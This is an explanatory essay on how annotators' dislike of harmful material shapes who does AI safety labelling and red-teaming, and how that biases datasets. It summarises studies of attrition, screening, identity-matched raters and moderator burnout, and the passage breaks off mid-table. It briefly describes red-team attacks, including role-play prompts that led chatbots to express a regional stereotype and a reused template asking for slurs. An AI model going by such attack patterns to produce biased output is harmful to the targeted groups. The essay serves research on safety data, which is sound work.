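# How disliked work affects safety labelling: assigning annotators, losing them, and the harms left unlabelled

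## What safety labelling is and where people drop out of it

In safety labelling, people produce data about harm that developers use to train and test AI models. These people, called annotators or raters, mark posts as hate speech or self-harm, pick the worse of two chatbot answers, or try to get a chatbot to misbehave. Some are employees, but many are contractors or crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Much of the material is unpleasant, and annotators often have some freedom to avoid it. This changes the data if those who avoid the material would have judged it differently from those who continue, or if nobody labels a topic at all. A model trained on the data may then change too.

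### Three kinds of work

Labelling harmful content resembles social media moderation. An annotator looks at a text or an image and assigns it to one or more harm categories from a developer's list. Developers use the labelled examples to train a classifier, a model that estimates whether a new text belongs to a category, and run it over what users type and what chatbots reply. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that OpenAI built to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate outputs for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence.

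In comparison labelling, the annotator sees two replies to the same message and picks the more harmful one, without needing a list of categories. A developer uses many such comparisons to train a preference model to score individual replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the chatbot to give replies that earn better scores. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected such comparisons at the AI company Anthropic for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They gave the workers no definition of "harmful" and relied on each worker's own sense of it, so what the scores mean depends a good deal on who the workers are.

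Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model produce harmful output, so that developers can record the failure and reduce it. Red-teamers have to invent the items they test, whereas content labellers receive theirs from somebody else. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. OpenAI's staff, for example, red-teamed each new version of their classifier before release and found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets. They then adjusted the training data.

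In practice the jobs overlap. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who worked in content moderation, data labelling or red-teaming in the summer of 2023, and 25 of them did more than one of these. This overlap makes research on moderators relevant to annotators. But moderators decide what stays on a platform, and those decisions may never train a model, so studies of moderators are fair evidence about annotators' distress and weak evidence about annotators' labels.

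### From the queue to the trained model

In the process that Markov and colleagues describe, OpenAI randomly sampled texts from the large volume that users typed into its models. Software masked personal information, and the current version of the classifier scored each text. Harmful texts are rare (only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm), so annotators who read a purely random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless material. OpenAI therefore sent them a mixture of random texts, texts that scored high for a harm category, and texts with the most uncertain scores. Using the model to help choose what people label is called active learning.

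Active learning works well for the classifier because it finds rare harms. In the OpenAI experiment, about 3.4% of randomly chosen texts received any undesired label, compared with roughly 40% of the texts that active learning chose. It probably also makes the annotator's day worse, because they see harmful texts more often. This is an inference from the two percentages; the experiment did not set out to test it.

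An annotator now reads the text against written instructions and attaches labels. Auditors inside the company check a small sample for each category. Half the sample is texts that annotators marked as undesired, and half is texts that the classifier rates as probably undesired. Later, engineers split the labelled data in two, train a model on each half, and use each model to score the other half. They flag texts where the score and the label disagree. Auditors check a portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of these are mislabelled, all the flagged texts go back to be relabelled. The text and its label are then used to train the next classifier, which helps to choose the next batch. These checks are good at finding labels that break the instructions, but they don't help where nobody has given a label.

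In the Anthropic pipeline, workers wrote attacks themselves instead of labelling items from a queue. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker read a warning about the content, wrote a short description of the planned attack, and then talked with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each conversation therefore produced both comparison pairs and a record of how far the model had failed. The pairs trained a preference model, which Anthropic used for RLHF and for a simpler method called rejection sampling, in which the model drafts sixteen replies and shows only the two that score as least harmful.

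Both accounts are several years old, so current pipelines may differ. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to disclose how their red teams work.

### Why people dislike the work, and why some enjoy it

The most obvious reason people leave is the material. Respondents to the survey by Zhang and colleagues commonly dealt with hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, and 61% of them reviewed or generated content for 30 to 40 hours a week. More hours of exposure correlated moderately with poorer sleep. Average sleep quality was still between "fair" and "good", and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare on average, which suggests that serious distress was far from universal in this group. But Zhang and colleagues recruited respondents through company contacts and referrals, and everyone in the study was in work, so the survey missed people whom the job had already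 driven out.

Red-teaming adds the discomfort of playing the wrongdoer. A tester may have to take on the persona of a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist, plan what that person would try, and then judge how bad the result is. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" because the red-teamer helps create the distressing content, while a moderator only observes it. The risk is moral injury, the distress from acting against one's own moral code. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. One of their interviewees liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because the attacks were then somebody else's idea.

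It is unclear how common such injury is. Pendse and colleagues argue largely by analogy with soldiers who have killed and with slaughterhouse workers. The closest parallel they cite is a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed bodily signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. This makes it plausible that attacking a chatbot can hurt the person doing it, but stress during an experiment doesn't establish lasting harm, and it is even weaker evidence that people would quit.

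Monotony and pay matter too. Red-teamers repeatedly simulate attacks and document the harm, and labellers may read for hours without a break. Pay on crowd platforms is often poor. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys that found median pay of around two dollars an hour on Mechanical Turk. One of them also found that workers did 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. These figures cover all kinds of crowd work, and safety projects can pay much better. Anthropic paid the reviewers of its red-team transcripts at least $20 an hour.

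Those reviewers seem to have enjoyed the work. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and several wrote that the tasks were fun. These results come from only 49 responses by 15 people to an optional survey, and Ganguli and colleagues had treated this group unusually well, paying them by time, keeping in daily contact and letting them skip tasks. The results are decent evidence that some people enjoy safety labelling when an employer organises it well. We can learn little from them about people who would have hated the work, because those people could easily have chosen not to take part. A sense of purpose can also outweigh the unpleasantness, and one respondent to the *AURA* survey found the work rewarding because it protected vulnerable users.

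### Four points at which dislike can act

People can decline the task before starting, and letting them decide for themselves, called *self-selection*, is often part of good research ethics. *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of ableist language about autistic people, relied on nine student volunteers, who heard in detail what the material was like before deciding whether to proceed. Some joined because they cared deeply about the subject, and at least three described themselves as neurodivergent. This probably improved the labels, since such annotators may notice slights that others miss, but it also made the nine an unusual group. Other workers have less choice. Díaz and colleagues report that crowdworkers often cannot tell in advance that a job contains disturbing content, and Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be in no position to refuse a request to red-team.

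Others start and then leave. *Attrition* covers quitting the job, abandoning a task halfway and being removed by the employer. The labels people made before leaving can stay in the dataset, while later items go to whoever remains, so the group of annotators may change during a project even if the instructions don't.

*Skipping* means staying in the job but passing over some items or topics. Anthropic's reviewers saw a preview of each harmful transcript and could move on to the next one, and its red-teamers could avoid any subject they found upsetting. These protections are sensible, but they also mean that who judges an item can depend partly on what each annotator can tolerate.

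Finally, people may stay and skip nothing but label differently. Some give an answer just good enough to pass, to save effort or discomfort, which survey researchers call *satisficing*. Some red-teamers at Anthropic reused a template asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the wish to earn more per hour, so it illustrates satisficing but doesn't show that dislike causes it. Habit may also dull people's reactions. One interviewee in the *AURA* study said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" judgement. A single remark proves nothing about error rates, but developers may not notice if labelling does change in these ways, because the labels still arrive on time and in full number.

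Researchers have rarely, if ever, measured the whole chain from a person's dislike of the material to a kind of harm that the model handles badly. They would have to record how people feel about the material, note what they decline or skip, find out how they would have labelled it, and then train models with and without the missing labels. Existing studies cover separate links. Zhang and colleagues asked about workers' experiences but did not connect them to labels. Ganguli and colleagues had attacks, labels and trained models, but they collected the data anonymously, so they could not test whether workers' demographic backgrounds affected the attacks they made.

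### Coverage gaps and perspective gaps

Drop-out can leave two kinds of gap in a dataset. A *coverage gap* is a harm category with too few items or attacks to train or test a model on. A *perspective gap* occurs when items are labelled, but the group that labelled them lacks people who would have judged them differently. A developer can have many labelled examples of harassment and still have a perspective gap if few of the annotators have ever been harassed.

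Díaz and colleagues gather evidence that annotators are not interchangeable, which makes the distinction matter more. Among people who have experienced abuse online, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. In a project on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, annotators with ties to the community labelled images very differently from trained social work graduate students. The Anthropic reviewers also disagreed a good deal with each other and with the original attacker about how far an attack had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of that disagreement is surely noise, but where it comes from differences in experience, replacing one person with another can change the label.

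When an annotator skips a post about self-harm, a managed queue passes it to someone willing to label it, which restores coverage but changes the mix of judges. If the skip has nothing to do with the label the person would have given, as when a browser crashes, little is lost beyond time. Skips can bias the result when labels are *missing not at random*, that is, missing for reasons connected with what the labels would have been. For example, suppose ten people open the same post, and six would call it severe and four mild. If three of the six find it too upsetting and skip it, the remaining vote is four to three for "mild", which reverses the majority among the ten. If the queue then finds three replacements who are not easily upset, and they also choose "mild", the post ends up with its full ten labels and a seven-to-three verdict, so a count of labels would not reveal the problem.

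Developers can partly design against this. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset of toxic language aimed at eight identity groups, has six labels per post, three from members of the targeted group and three from outsiders. The quota guarantees that group members label every post, but those who agreed to read toxic posts about people like themselves may have different views from those who declined.

Open-ended red-teaming leaves no record of the attacks people choose not to write. When a red-teamer avoids writing an attack about child abuse and writes one about insults instead, no skipped task returns to a queue for a colleague to pick up. Ganguli and colleagues knew that their collection lacked certain successful attacks because their own staff had found them separately through informal testing. Without an outside comparison like this, a developer looking at an empty category cannot tell whether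 the model is safe there, whether nobody thought of trying, or whether the people who thought of it did not want to.

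## How people are assigned to work they may dislike

Annotators may pick labelling work from a list of paid tasks, agree to it through a contractor, get it from a manager, or receive an invitation because they belong to a group that the material attacks. Each practice keeps out different people. Researchers have described these practices fairly often but have rarely counted who drops out under them, so we mostly have to infer who is missing.

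### Open choice

On a crowd platform, a developer posts a task with a description and a price, and workers decide whether to take it. Those who dislike hateful or violent text can skip the task and lose only the pay. The pool of workers is unusual even before anyone opts out. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites survey research in which most crowdworkers were between 18 and 34, and women were the majority in the United States but a minority in most other countries.

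Self-selection screens out fewer reluctant workers when people need the money. Suppose 100 workers see a listing for labelling posts about self-harm, and 40 of them would hate the task. If half of those 40 can afford to refuse, the developer gets 80 workers, 20 of whom hate it. The share of reluctant workers has fallen from 40% to 25%, and the 20 who remain are the ones with the fewest alternatives. Whether workers refuse the task therefore depends on their income as well as their dislike of it, so a developer can't assume that everyone who accepted was comfortable with the material.

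If a task's description leaves out the disturbing content, people who would have declined find out only after opening the task, when they have to either quit and lose the time they spent or do work they dislike. A warning like the one Anthropic gave its red-teamers is fairer. But when someone reads a warning and closes the page, the developer gets no labels from them and isn't told why they left.

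Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, advertised a red-teaming study in two Korean online communities, with a notice warning that the content might be offensive. They heard from 117 interested people. Even this careful count leaves out everyone who read the notice and did not respond, whether because of the warning or because they were busy.

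### Opting in through a vendor

According to Markov and colleagues, OpenAI's data vendors chose annotators for its content classifier based on their skill and their willingness to do difficult work. Counsellors vetted the annotators before they opted in, and the annotators learned about the risks of working with sensitive data. They had access to mental health resources and could opt out at any point.

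These terms are better than simply listing the work on a crowd platform, but they also filter out people who are unwilling, don't satisfy a counsellor or don't label accurately by OpenAI's standards. Markov and colleagues do not report what the counsellors looked for, how many people they turned away or how many annotators later left. The effect of this filtering on the labels could be anything from negligible to serious.

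The accuracy requirement also filters annotators. OpenAI wrote its instructions to leave as little room as possible for subjective judgement, and it retrained annotators when audits found problems in a category. Annotators whose own sense of harm differs from the instructions have to set it aside or keep failing audits. Markov and colleagues cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech, and they warn that majority votes can mute the opinions of marginalised groups.

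DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a looser arrangement for a study of toxic text from language models, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). It recruited contractors through Google's internal labelling platform, which paid them for their time rather than per item. The contractors read the opening of a text and a model's continuation, and rated how toxic the continuation was. Training took about an hour and included a module on well-being. Contractors decided how much time to spend on this task and could split their time with others that had no toxic content. Some opted out altogether, though Welbl and colleagues do not say how many.

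Letting people divide their time is humane, and it probably keeps some who would otherwise leave. It also changes whose judgements make up the dataset. At the same working speed, an annotator who rates toxic text for six hours a week produces three times as many labels as one who stops after two. Welbl and colleagues collected at least three ratings per text from a pool of 49 annotators, so no single person decided a label, but collecting three ratings does not ensure a balance between tolerant and sensitive annotators.

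Many of those who stayed found the work hard. Welbl and colleagues asked annotators how the task affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without negative language, and counted each person's most negative answer. About 30% chose "much more" negative, 32% "a bit more", 26% "the same" and 11% "less". Counting only the worst answer exaggerates how people felt on a typical day. But new annotators first saw the question after 100 annotations, so anyone who gave up sooner never answered it. The survey is good evidence that willing annotators can still dislike the work, and it probably understates how negatively the full group of recruits felt.

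The OpenAI terms date from 2022 and the DeepMind terms from 2021. They show what two leading laboratories considered reasonable at the time, but they are weak evidence of what work annotators are offering to do in 2026 and on what conditions.

### Assignment by a manager

Inside a company, workers may not get to choose whether they do work they dislike. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. On one government project, six junior red-teamers tested a system that seventeen senior engineers defended. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues conclude that the work frequently falls to students, recent graduates and women, who have little authority in their organisations. They recruited interviewees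 through social networks and referrals, so the interviews show that this happens but not how often.

The clearest example of dislike affecting who is assigned work is the testing of AI-generated pornography. One participant, a 27-year-old woman at a technology company, described a red team that had more men than women when she joined. A male colleague had told her that looking at the material affected his sex life, and he had resigned. Her manager also thought the work could harm men's health. Managers moved men off the task and women onto it until women did all the pornography testing. Ren and colleagues report that managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit.

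The men's discomfort got them out of the work, while the managers expected the women to cope. We can learn from this who had to stay, but very little about who minded. A woman who needs the job, or who thinks complaining won't help, looks just as "stable" as one who doesn't mind the images. The account comes from a single participant and is partly second-hand, so it is best read as showing that dislike can change who is on a team, and therefore whose judgement the company relies on, without anyone deciding to make that change.

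The change of staff could plausibly have altered the team's findings, but Ren and colleagues did not compare the men's judgements with the women's, so its effect is unknown. Goyal and colleagues cite an analysis of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings on average than men, for reasons that remain unclear. That analysis concerned written insults, so it would be rash to use it to predict how women judge sexual images.

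Managers also divide up subjects. At a social media platform in the same interview study, each of four team members monitored a different list of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those lists. If one of them finds a subject unbearable and tests it lightly, nobody else is monitoring the same words. Another participant's company recruited particularly aggressive users to attack its system alongside the professionals. This is a sensible way to find people who want to do the work, but people who enjoy being disruptive may not think of the same harms as people who have suffered them.

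### Matching by identity

Some researchers deliberately assign material to the people it targets for labelling. This is the most direct way to close a perspective gap, but it also exposes people to the items most likely to hurt them.

Goyal and colleagues at Google and its sister unit Jigsaw formed three pools of raters in the United States. Raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in a control pool as neither. All three pools rated the same 25,500 news comments, a third of which mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool, for a total of 382,500.

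A contractor recruited the raters, who were all English speakers between 18 and 35. Candidates had to match an answer key on at least 75% of the practice questions, and the contractor chose the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test so that raters wouldn't learn a "right" answer to the question under study. They also told raters why they were in a particular pool and offered a chatroom for support. The contractor assured the researchers that it paid raters at least the minimum wage.

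To limit exposure, the researchers drew only 30% of the comments from those that scored above 0.6 on Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. But Perspective's scores were usually closer to the control pool's views. One comment pointed out, with a "just saying", that a killer was black and his victims white. Perspective gave it 0.38, and no control rater called it toxic, but every African American rater did. A limit based on such scores therefore protects raters less well from comments that mainly their own group finds toxic than from comments that everyone finds toxic.

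The pools did differ, though mostly by small amounts and in both directions. On a four-point toxicity scale, the average scores of the African American and control pools were at least a point apart for 12.4% of comments, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was 12.5%. About 71% of these contested comments mentioned an identity group, compared with roughly half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Goyal and colleagues also compared the odds of each label, meaning the chance that a rater applies it divided by the chance that they don't:

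| Label | Control pool's odds relative to the African American pool | Control pool's odds relative to the LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

A number below 1 means that the control pool applied the label less readily. The gap is widest for threats, but the pools disagreed sharply about threats on no more than 0.5% of comments. But where the identity pools and the control pool disagreed sharply about toxicity, the control pool more often called the comment toxic. For example, four of five control raters judged "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" to be toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. Belonging to a group can make someone better at recognising sympathy as well as abuse.

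Goyal and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each pool's ratings. They measured the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the LGBTQ pool's classifier did best (0.79), followed by the control pool's (0.75) and the African American pool's (0.71). The order reversed on a test set of news comments, where the African American pool's classifier scored 0.91, the control pool's 0.90 and the LGBTQ pool's 0.87. The choice of annotators affected the classifier, but no pool's classifier did best on every test set. People labelled the test sets too, so a high score partly reflects agreement with those annotators.

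The study is strong evidence that assigning annotators by identity can change labels. It is weaker evidence of how African American or LGBTQ people in general would rate the comments, because everyone in the pools was under 36, had passed the test and had agreed to rate comments of this kind.

Kim and colleagues studied how such work affects the people who do it. Their participants had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many South Koreans regard as inferior. Twenty of them spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini express this stereotype, drawing on their own lives. One private tutor, who had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors from prestigious universities, had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor and then belittles the tutor on the phone to a friend. Participants made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded.

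The participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose with an effect size of 1.08 (by convention, 0.8 counts as large), and negative emotions rose almost as much. Participants became more conscious of the stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47, only just statistically significant). Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly. The researchers were worried enough by the reactions of five of the twenty participants to recommend follow-up support. One participant described a pounding heart, and others felt ashamed or feared for their future.

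Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Kim and colleagues report that taking part gave people a stronger sense of agency and empowerment, because they saw themselves as protecting others from biased AI. These benefits were reported in interviews, while the negative effects were measured by questionnaire, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. The study was also small, had no comparison group and measured people straight after a single session. It convincingly shows a short-term negative effect, but not what months of this work would do.

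### Screening and the people it removes

Those twenty had already passed a psychological screen, which makes the five worrying reactions more striking. Kim and colleagues gave applicants a standard questionnaire about trauma symptoms and excluded seven who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness. They gave those seven information about counselling, then chose the final twenty partly for their experience of the stereotype.

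Excluding the seven was surely right for a study designed to provoke discriminatory replies. But the experiences that cause strong reactions to a stereotype may also help a person recognise it. In an exploratory analysis of twenty people, Kim and colleagues found that participants who were more sensitive to bias made more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49. The participants themselves judged how harmful the replies were, so the more sensitive ones may simply have counted more replies as harmful. Sensitivity to bias also differs from trauma symptoms. Even so, a developer that screens for calm temperaments could lose some of its best testers.

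Gentler screening could have a similar effect. In the same study, people who were more satisfied with their university became less distressed (a correlation of −0.45). A developer who used this finding to choose the people whom the work would upset least would favour graduates content with their university, who might have less to report about the stigma.

Clinical screening alone would probably change average labels very little. It excluded seven of 117 applicants, or 6%. Suppose everyone in that 6% would call a certain post harmful, while the other applicants would split evenly. Then 53% of all applicants would call it harmful, compared with 50% after screening. That difference could change the result of a close vote, but it would leave most labels unchanged. Self-selection could matter far more, because any number of people can ignore a listing.

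Losing 6% of testers matters more in red-teaming, because one of them might have found a kind of attack that nobody else would have tried. No study cited here has measured how often this happens, and testing it by exposing people with trauma symptoms to abuse would defeat the purpose of the screen. A developer could at least compare the application forms of accepted and excluded applicants. If the excluded group had suffered different kinds of discrimination, the developer could add those to its test plan without asking anyone to relive them.

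### Disclosure when refusing is costly

Consent depends on people knowing what they will see before they accept. Kim and colleagues disclosed the risk in the advertisement, before enrolment, and aloud at the start of the session. Participants could stop at any time and keep the full $38 payment. One of the twenty stopped ten minutes early. Because leaving did not reduce their pay, staying is reasonable evidence of consent.

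An employee who learns about the material at hiring is in a weaker position, especially where jobs are scarce. *India's AI Boom Runs on Women's Unpaid Care and Cognitive Labour* (BehanBox, 2026) describes how a shortage of formal jobs in India and the promise of flexible, remote work draw young people and educated women into poorly paid data work. The growth of generative AI has often increased these workers' exposure to extreme and violent content. The employer may also be several steps removed from the developer. In BehanBox's example, a worker at an outsourcing centre in Chittoor is on the payroll of a start-up in Hyderabad and labels data for a company in London. Each company in that chain would have to pass on an honest account of the material for it to reach the applicant.

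The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes Indian content moderators with low pay, little training and rare access to mental health support. Many were new graduates who hoped the job would help them start a career, and few were likely to complain during an employment crisis. Annotators have much the same incentive to accept a bad job, though this evidence is about moderators.

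Disclosing what the work involves probably deters applicants who need the job much less than it deters volunteers for a one-off study. Some applicants will take the job even though they dread the material, so the pool of annotators may have a wider range of reactions than it would if people chose freely. That is a poor reason to hire people who cannot afford to refuse. It also doesn't assure the developer that the labels will be good, because annotators who dread the work may later leave, skip items or rush through them.

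## Who leaves and who stays

A crowdworker who dislikes a task can close the browser and lose a few minutes of unpaid effort, whereas an employee who quits loses a salary. We should therefore expect different people to leave in each case. Researchers have logged how crowdworkers abandon short tasks, mostly on milder subjects than abuse or self-harm, and have surveyed content moderators over months of employment. Very few comparable records exist for safety labelling.

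### Abandoning a short task

*All Those Wasted Hours* (Han, Roitero and colleagues, 2019) defines task abandonment as previewing or beginning a task and deciding not to complete it. This includes workers who leave after reading the instructions and those who give up on the last item. Crowd platforms normally give developers no information about unfinished work, so Han and colleagues added their own logging to a large project in which workers judged whether documents were relevant to a topic. Workers completed 7,067 tasks and abandoned 11,563. *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing* (Han, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) reports that workers spent 616 hours on abandoned tasks and 1,693 hours on completed ones, so more than a quarter of their working time was unpaid.

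Judging misinformation is closer to safety labelling, because workers have to assess contested statements that may touch on their own politics. Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, paid American workers $2 to judge eleven statements, mostly by politicians, and to find a web page supporting each verdict. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* and *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* cover similar tasks about the pandemic, and Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, reports on a later study of workers' biases. All four count people who chose to leave separately from people who failed the quality checks too many times:

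| Study | Workers who started | Finished | Abandoned | Failed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soprano and colleagues | 681 | 29% | 52% | 18% |
| *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) | 1,136 | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) | several batches, averaged | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Soprano | 2,742 | 11% | 75% | 14% |

Of the 87% of people who abandoned that task, about 85% left before judging a single statement. Among those who judged at least one, roughly a third finished. The early leavers are much like people who see a listing and ignore it, so the 87% rate makes the problem look worse than it is.

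Early leaving also affects the feedback developers get about a task. Soprano and colleagues invited comments at the end of their task, but 27% of the people who started had left straight after the opening questionnaire. The vast majority of workers who commented said they had enjoyed the task and wanted more like it, so a developer who relied on these comments would conclude that the work was popular.

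Dislike of the material ranked low among the reasons workers gave for abandoning tasks. Han and colleagues surveyed 100 workers on Mechanical Turk and 100 on Figure Eight, another crowd platform, and asked how much various factors influenced that decision. On a scale from 1 (no influence) to 5 (high influence), Mechanical Turk workers gave pay an average of 4.47 and completion time 4.38. Figure Eight workers rated task clarity highest, at 4.01. The type of content, which included boring, explicit and disturbing material, averaged about 2.8 on both platforms, and no factor scored lower.

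This is good evidence about crowd work in general, but it probably understates the role of dislike in safety labelling. The survey covered every kind of task, and most crowd tasks contain nothing upsetting. It also grouped boredom with disgust. The average of 2.8 could come from a minority of workers who leave disturbing tasks at once and a majority who rarely see any.

Another of the workers' complaints does apply to harm labels. Nearly 32% of the Figure Eight workers mentioned abandoning subjective tasks because they can't tell how the person paying will evaluate their answers. Only 1% of the Mechanical Turk workers did, so this reason for leaving may depend on how a platform treats people whose answers it rejects. Whether a joke counts as harassment is often subjective, so some workers may leave a harm-labelling task because they fear for their accuracy record, even if the jokes don't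 bother them.

Han and colleagues also ran an experiment on why workers leave. In the basic version, workers judged six documents for 30 cents with no quality checks, and about 47% abandoned the task. Cutting the pay to 10 cents raised this to 52%. Adding a comprehension question and two documents with known answers raised abandonment to 92%. Such checks are meant to remove careless workers, but in safety labelling they can also drive out careful people who disagree with the answer key, as OpenAI's accuracy requirement could.

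### Whether the leavers would have labelled differently

Attrition biases the labels only if the leavers would have judged differently from those who stayed. Han and colleagues could partly test this, because their logs included workers' judgements from before they abandoned a task. They measured agreement between workers' and experts' judgements using Krippendorff's alpha (as with Fleiss's kappa, 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). On average, alpha was 0.74 for workers who completed the task and 0.33 for those who abandoned it. About 40% of the leavers spent less than half a minute per document, compared with 15% of those who finished.

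Han and colleagues' result is strong evidence that leavers can differ from stayers, but only weak evidence that the people who leave safety labelling are worse annotators. The comparison favours the people who finished, because they could not submit the task without passing its quality checks. It also leaves out the two-thirds of abandonments that happened before the worker judged any document. Whether a newspaper article is relevant to a topic is also more settled than whether a post is hateful, and, as with trauma screening, the people whom a post upsets most may be among its best judges.

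Psychologists have found that people who leave can also hold different opinions from those who stay. *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) showed that participants in online experiments often quit at different rates depending on which version of the task they receive. Collins's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes one of their demonstrations, which asked people to write about either eyeliner or aftershave. The eyeliner group appeared to weigh about 23 pounds less than the aftershave group because many participants dropped out once they saw the topic, after which women made up 43% of the eyeliner group and 30% of the aftershave group.

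In another experiment, more relevant to labelling, Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them write an explanation of it, and then asked everyone for their position again. Nobody dropped out of the group that wrote nothing, but 36% of the group that had to write did, and most of those dropouts opposed gun control. Their absence made it seem that explaining a position made people more supportive of gun restrictions.

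To see how large such an effect can be, suppose the writing group began with 50 supporters and 49 opponents. A dropout rate of 36% removes 36 people. If 27 of them are opponents and 9 are supporters, 41 supporters and 22 opponents remain, and support has risen from 51% to 65% without anyone changing their mind. (The starting split and the division of the dropouts are invented; the dropout rate is from the experiment.)

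A developer could make the same mistake when comparing two sets of labelling instructions. If one set contains graphic examples, some annotators may leave after reading them. Those who remain might call fewer posts severe, and the developer might conclude that the instructions made people more lenient. Recording how many people left under each version, and any answers they had already given, would at least show that the groups were no longer comparable.

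Zhou and Fishbach halved attrition by telling people how much dropping out damages research and having them copy out a promise to answer open-ended questions. This seems fine for a paragraph about gun control, but when the task is labelling self-harm or child abuse, it would pressure people who may have good reason to stop.

### What a sense of purpose changes

The number of people who stay with a task can depend on what they think it is for, as Chandler and Kapelner (2012) show in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images, and divided them at random into three groups. The first group was told that they were helping researchers identify tumour cells, and was thanked for it in a video. The second had to mark "objects of interest" and received no explanation. The third also received no explanation,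 and was told that nobody would keep their labels.

Everyone had to watch a three-minute instructional video and pass a quiz before earning anything. The first image paid 10 cents, and the rate then fell by a cent per image until it reached 2 cents. Workers could stop whenever they liked.

| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre |
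|---|---|---|---|
| The work helps cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No explanation | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Nobody will keep the labels | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Giving people a purpose made them more likely to start and to continue, but it didn't clearly improve their accuracy. Telling people that their labels were worthless reduced accuracy by about 7 percentage points in Chandler and Kapelner's main analysis, but didn't clearly change how many images they labelled. Its effect on participation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

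Accuracy may have fallen because people took less care or because the more accurate people left. The table allows a rough test. If the extra 3.9% of workers in the no-explanation group who would have left on hearing that their labels were worthless had all been perfect labellers, removing them would lower the average accuracy of those who remained from 65.1% to about 63.2%. The actual figure was 61.4%, so even this extreme assumption explains only about half of the gap, and the rest must come from less careful work or from chance. Chandler and Kapelner think the leavers were in fact worse labellers, in which case the loss of care was larger than it appears.

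People who stay a long time aren't necessarily the best workers. Those who had already labelled more than ten images were 14 percentage points less accurate. Chandler and Kapelner suggest this may be because people who label very many images work too fast.

A sense of purpose probably keeps some people in safety labelling too, but the size of the effect is much harder to predict. Labelling tumour cells is unlikely to distress anyone, and the workers were deciding whether to spend a few more minutes for a few more cents. Chandler and Kapelner warn that the results don't easily extend to long-term employment.

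### Moderators who disappear from a survey

The most detailed figures on longer employment come from TaskUs, an outsourcing company. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 311 TaskUs moderators, most of them in Southeast Asia, who had access to the company's resilience training. The researchers, who all worked for TaskUs, sorted the answers into three waves by time in the job: up to 3 months, 5 to 10 months, and 11 to 16 months. The first two waves have data for all 311 moderators, but the third has data for only 131.

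One questionnaire measured burnout on a scale from 10 to 50, where anything up to 22 counts as low. If we simply read the averages for everyone who answered, burnout rises between the first two waves and then falls. The fall disappears when we follow the same 131 people throughout:

| Group | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
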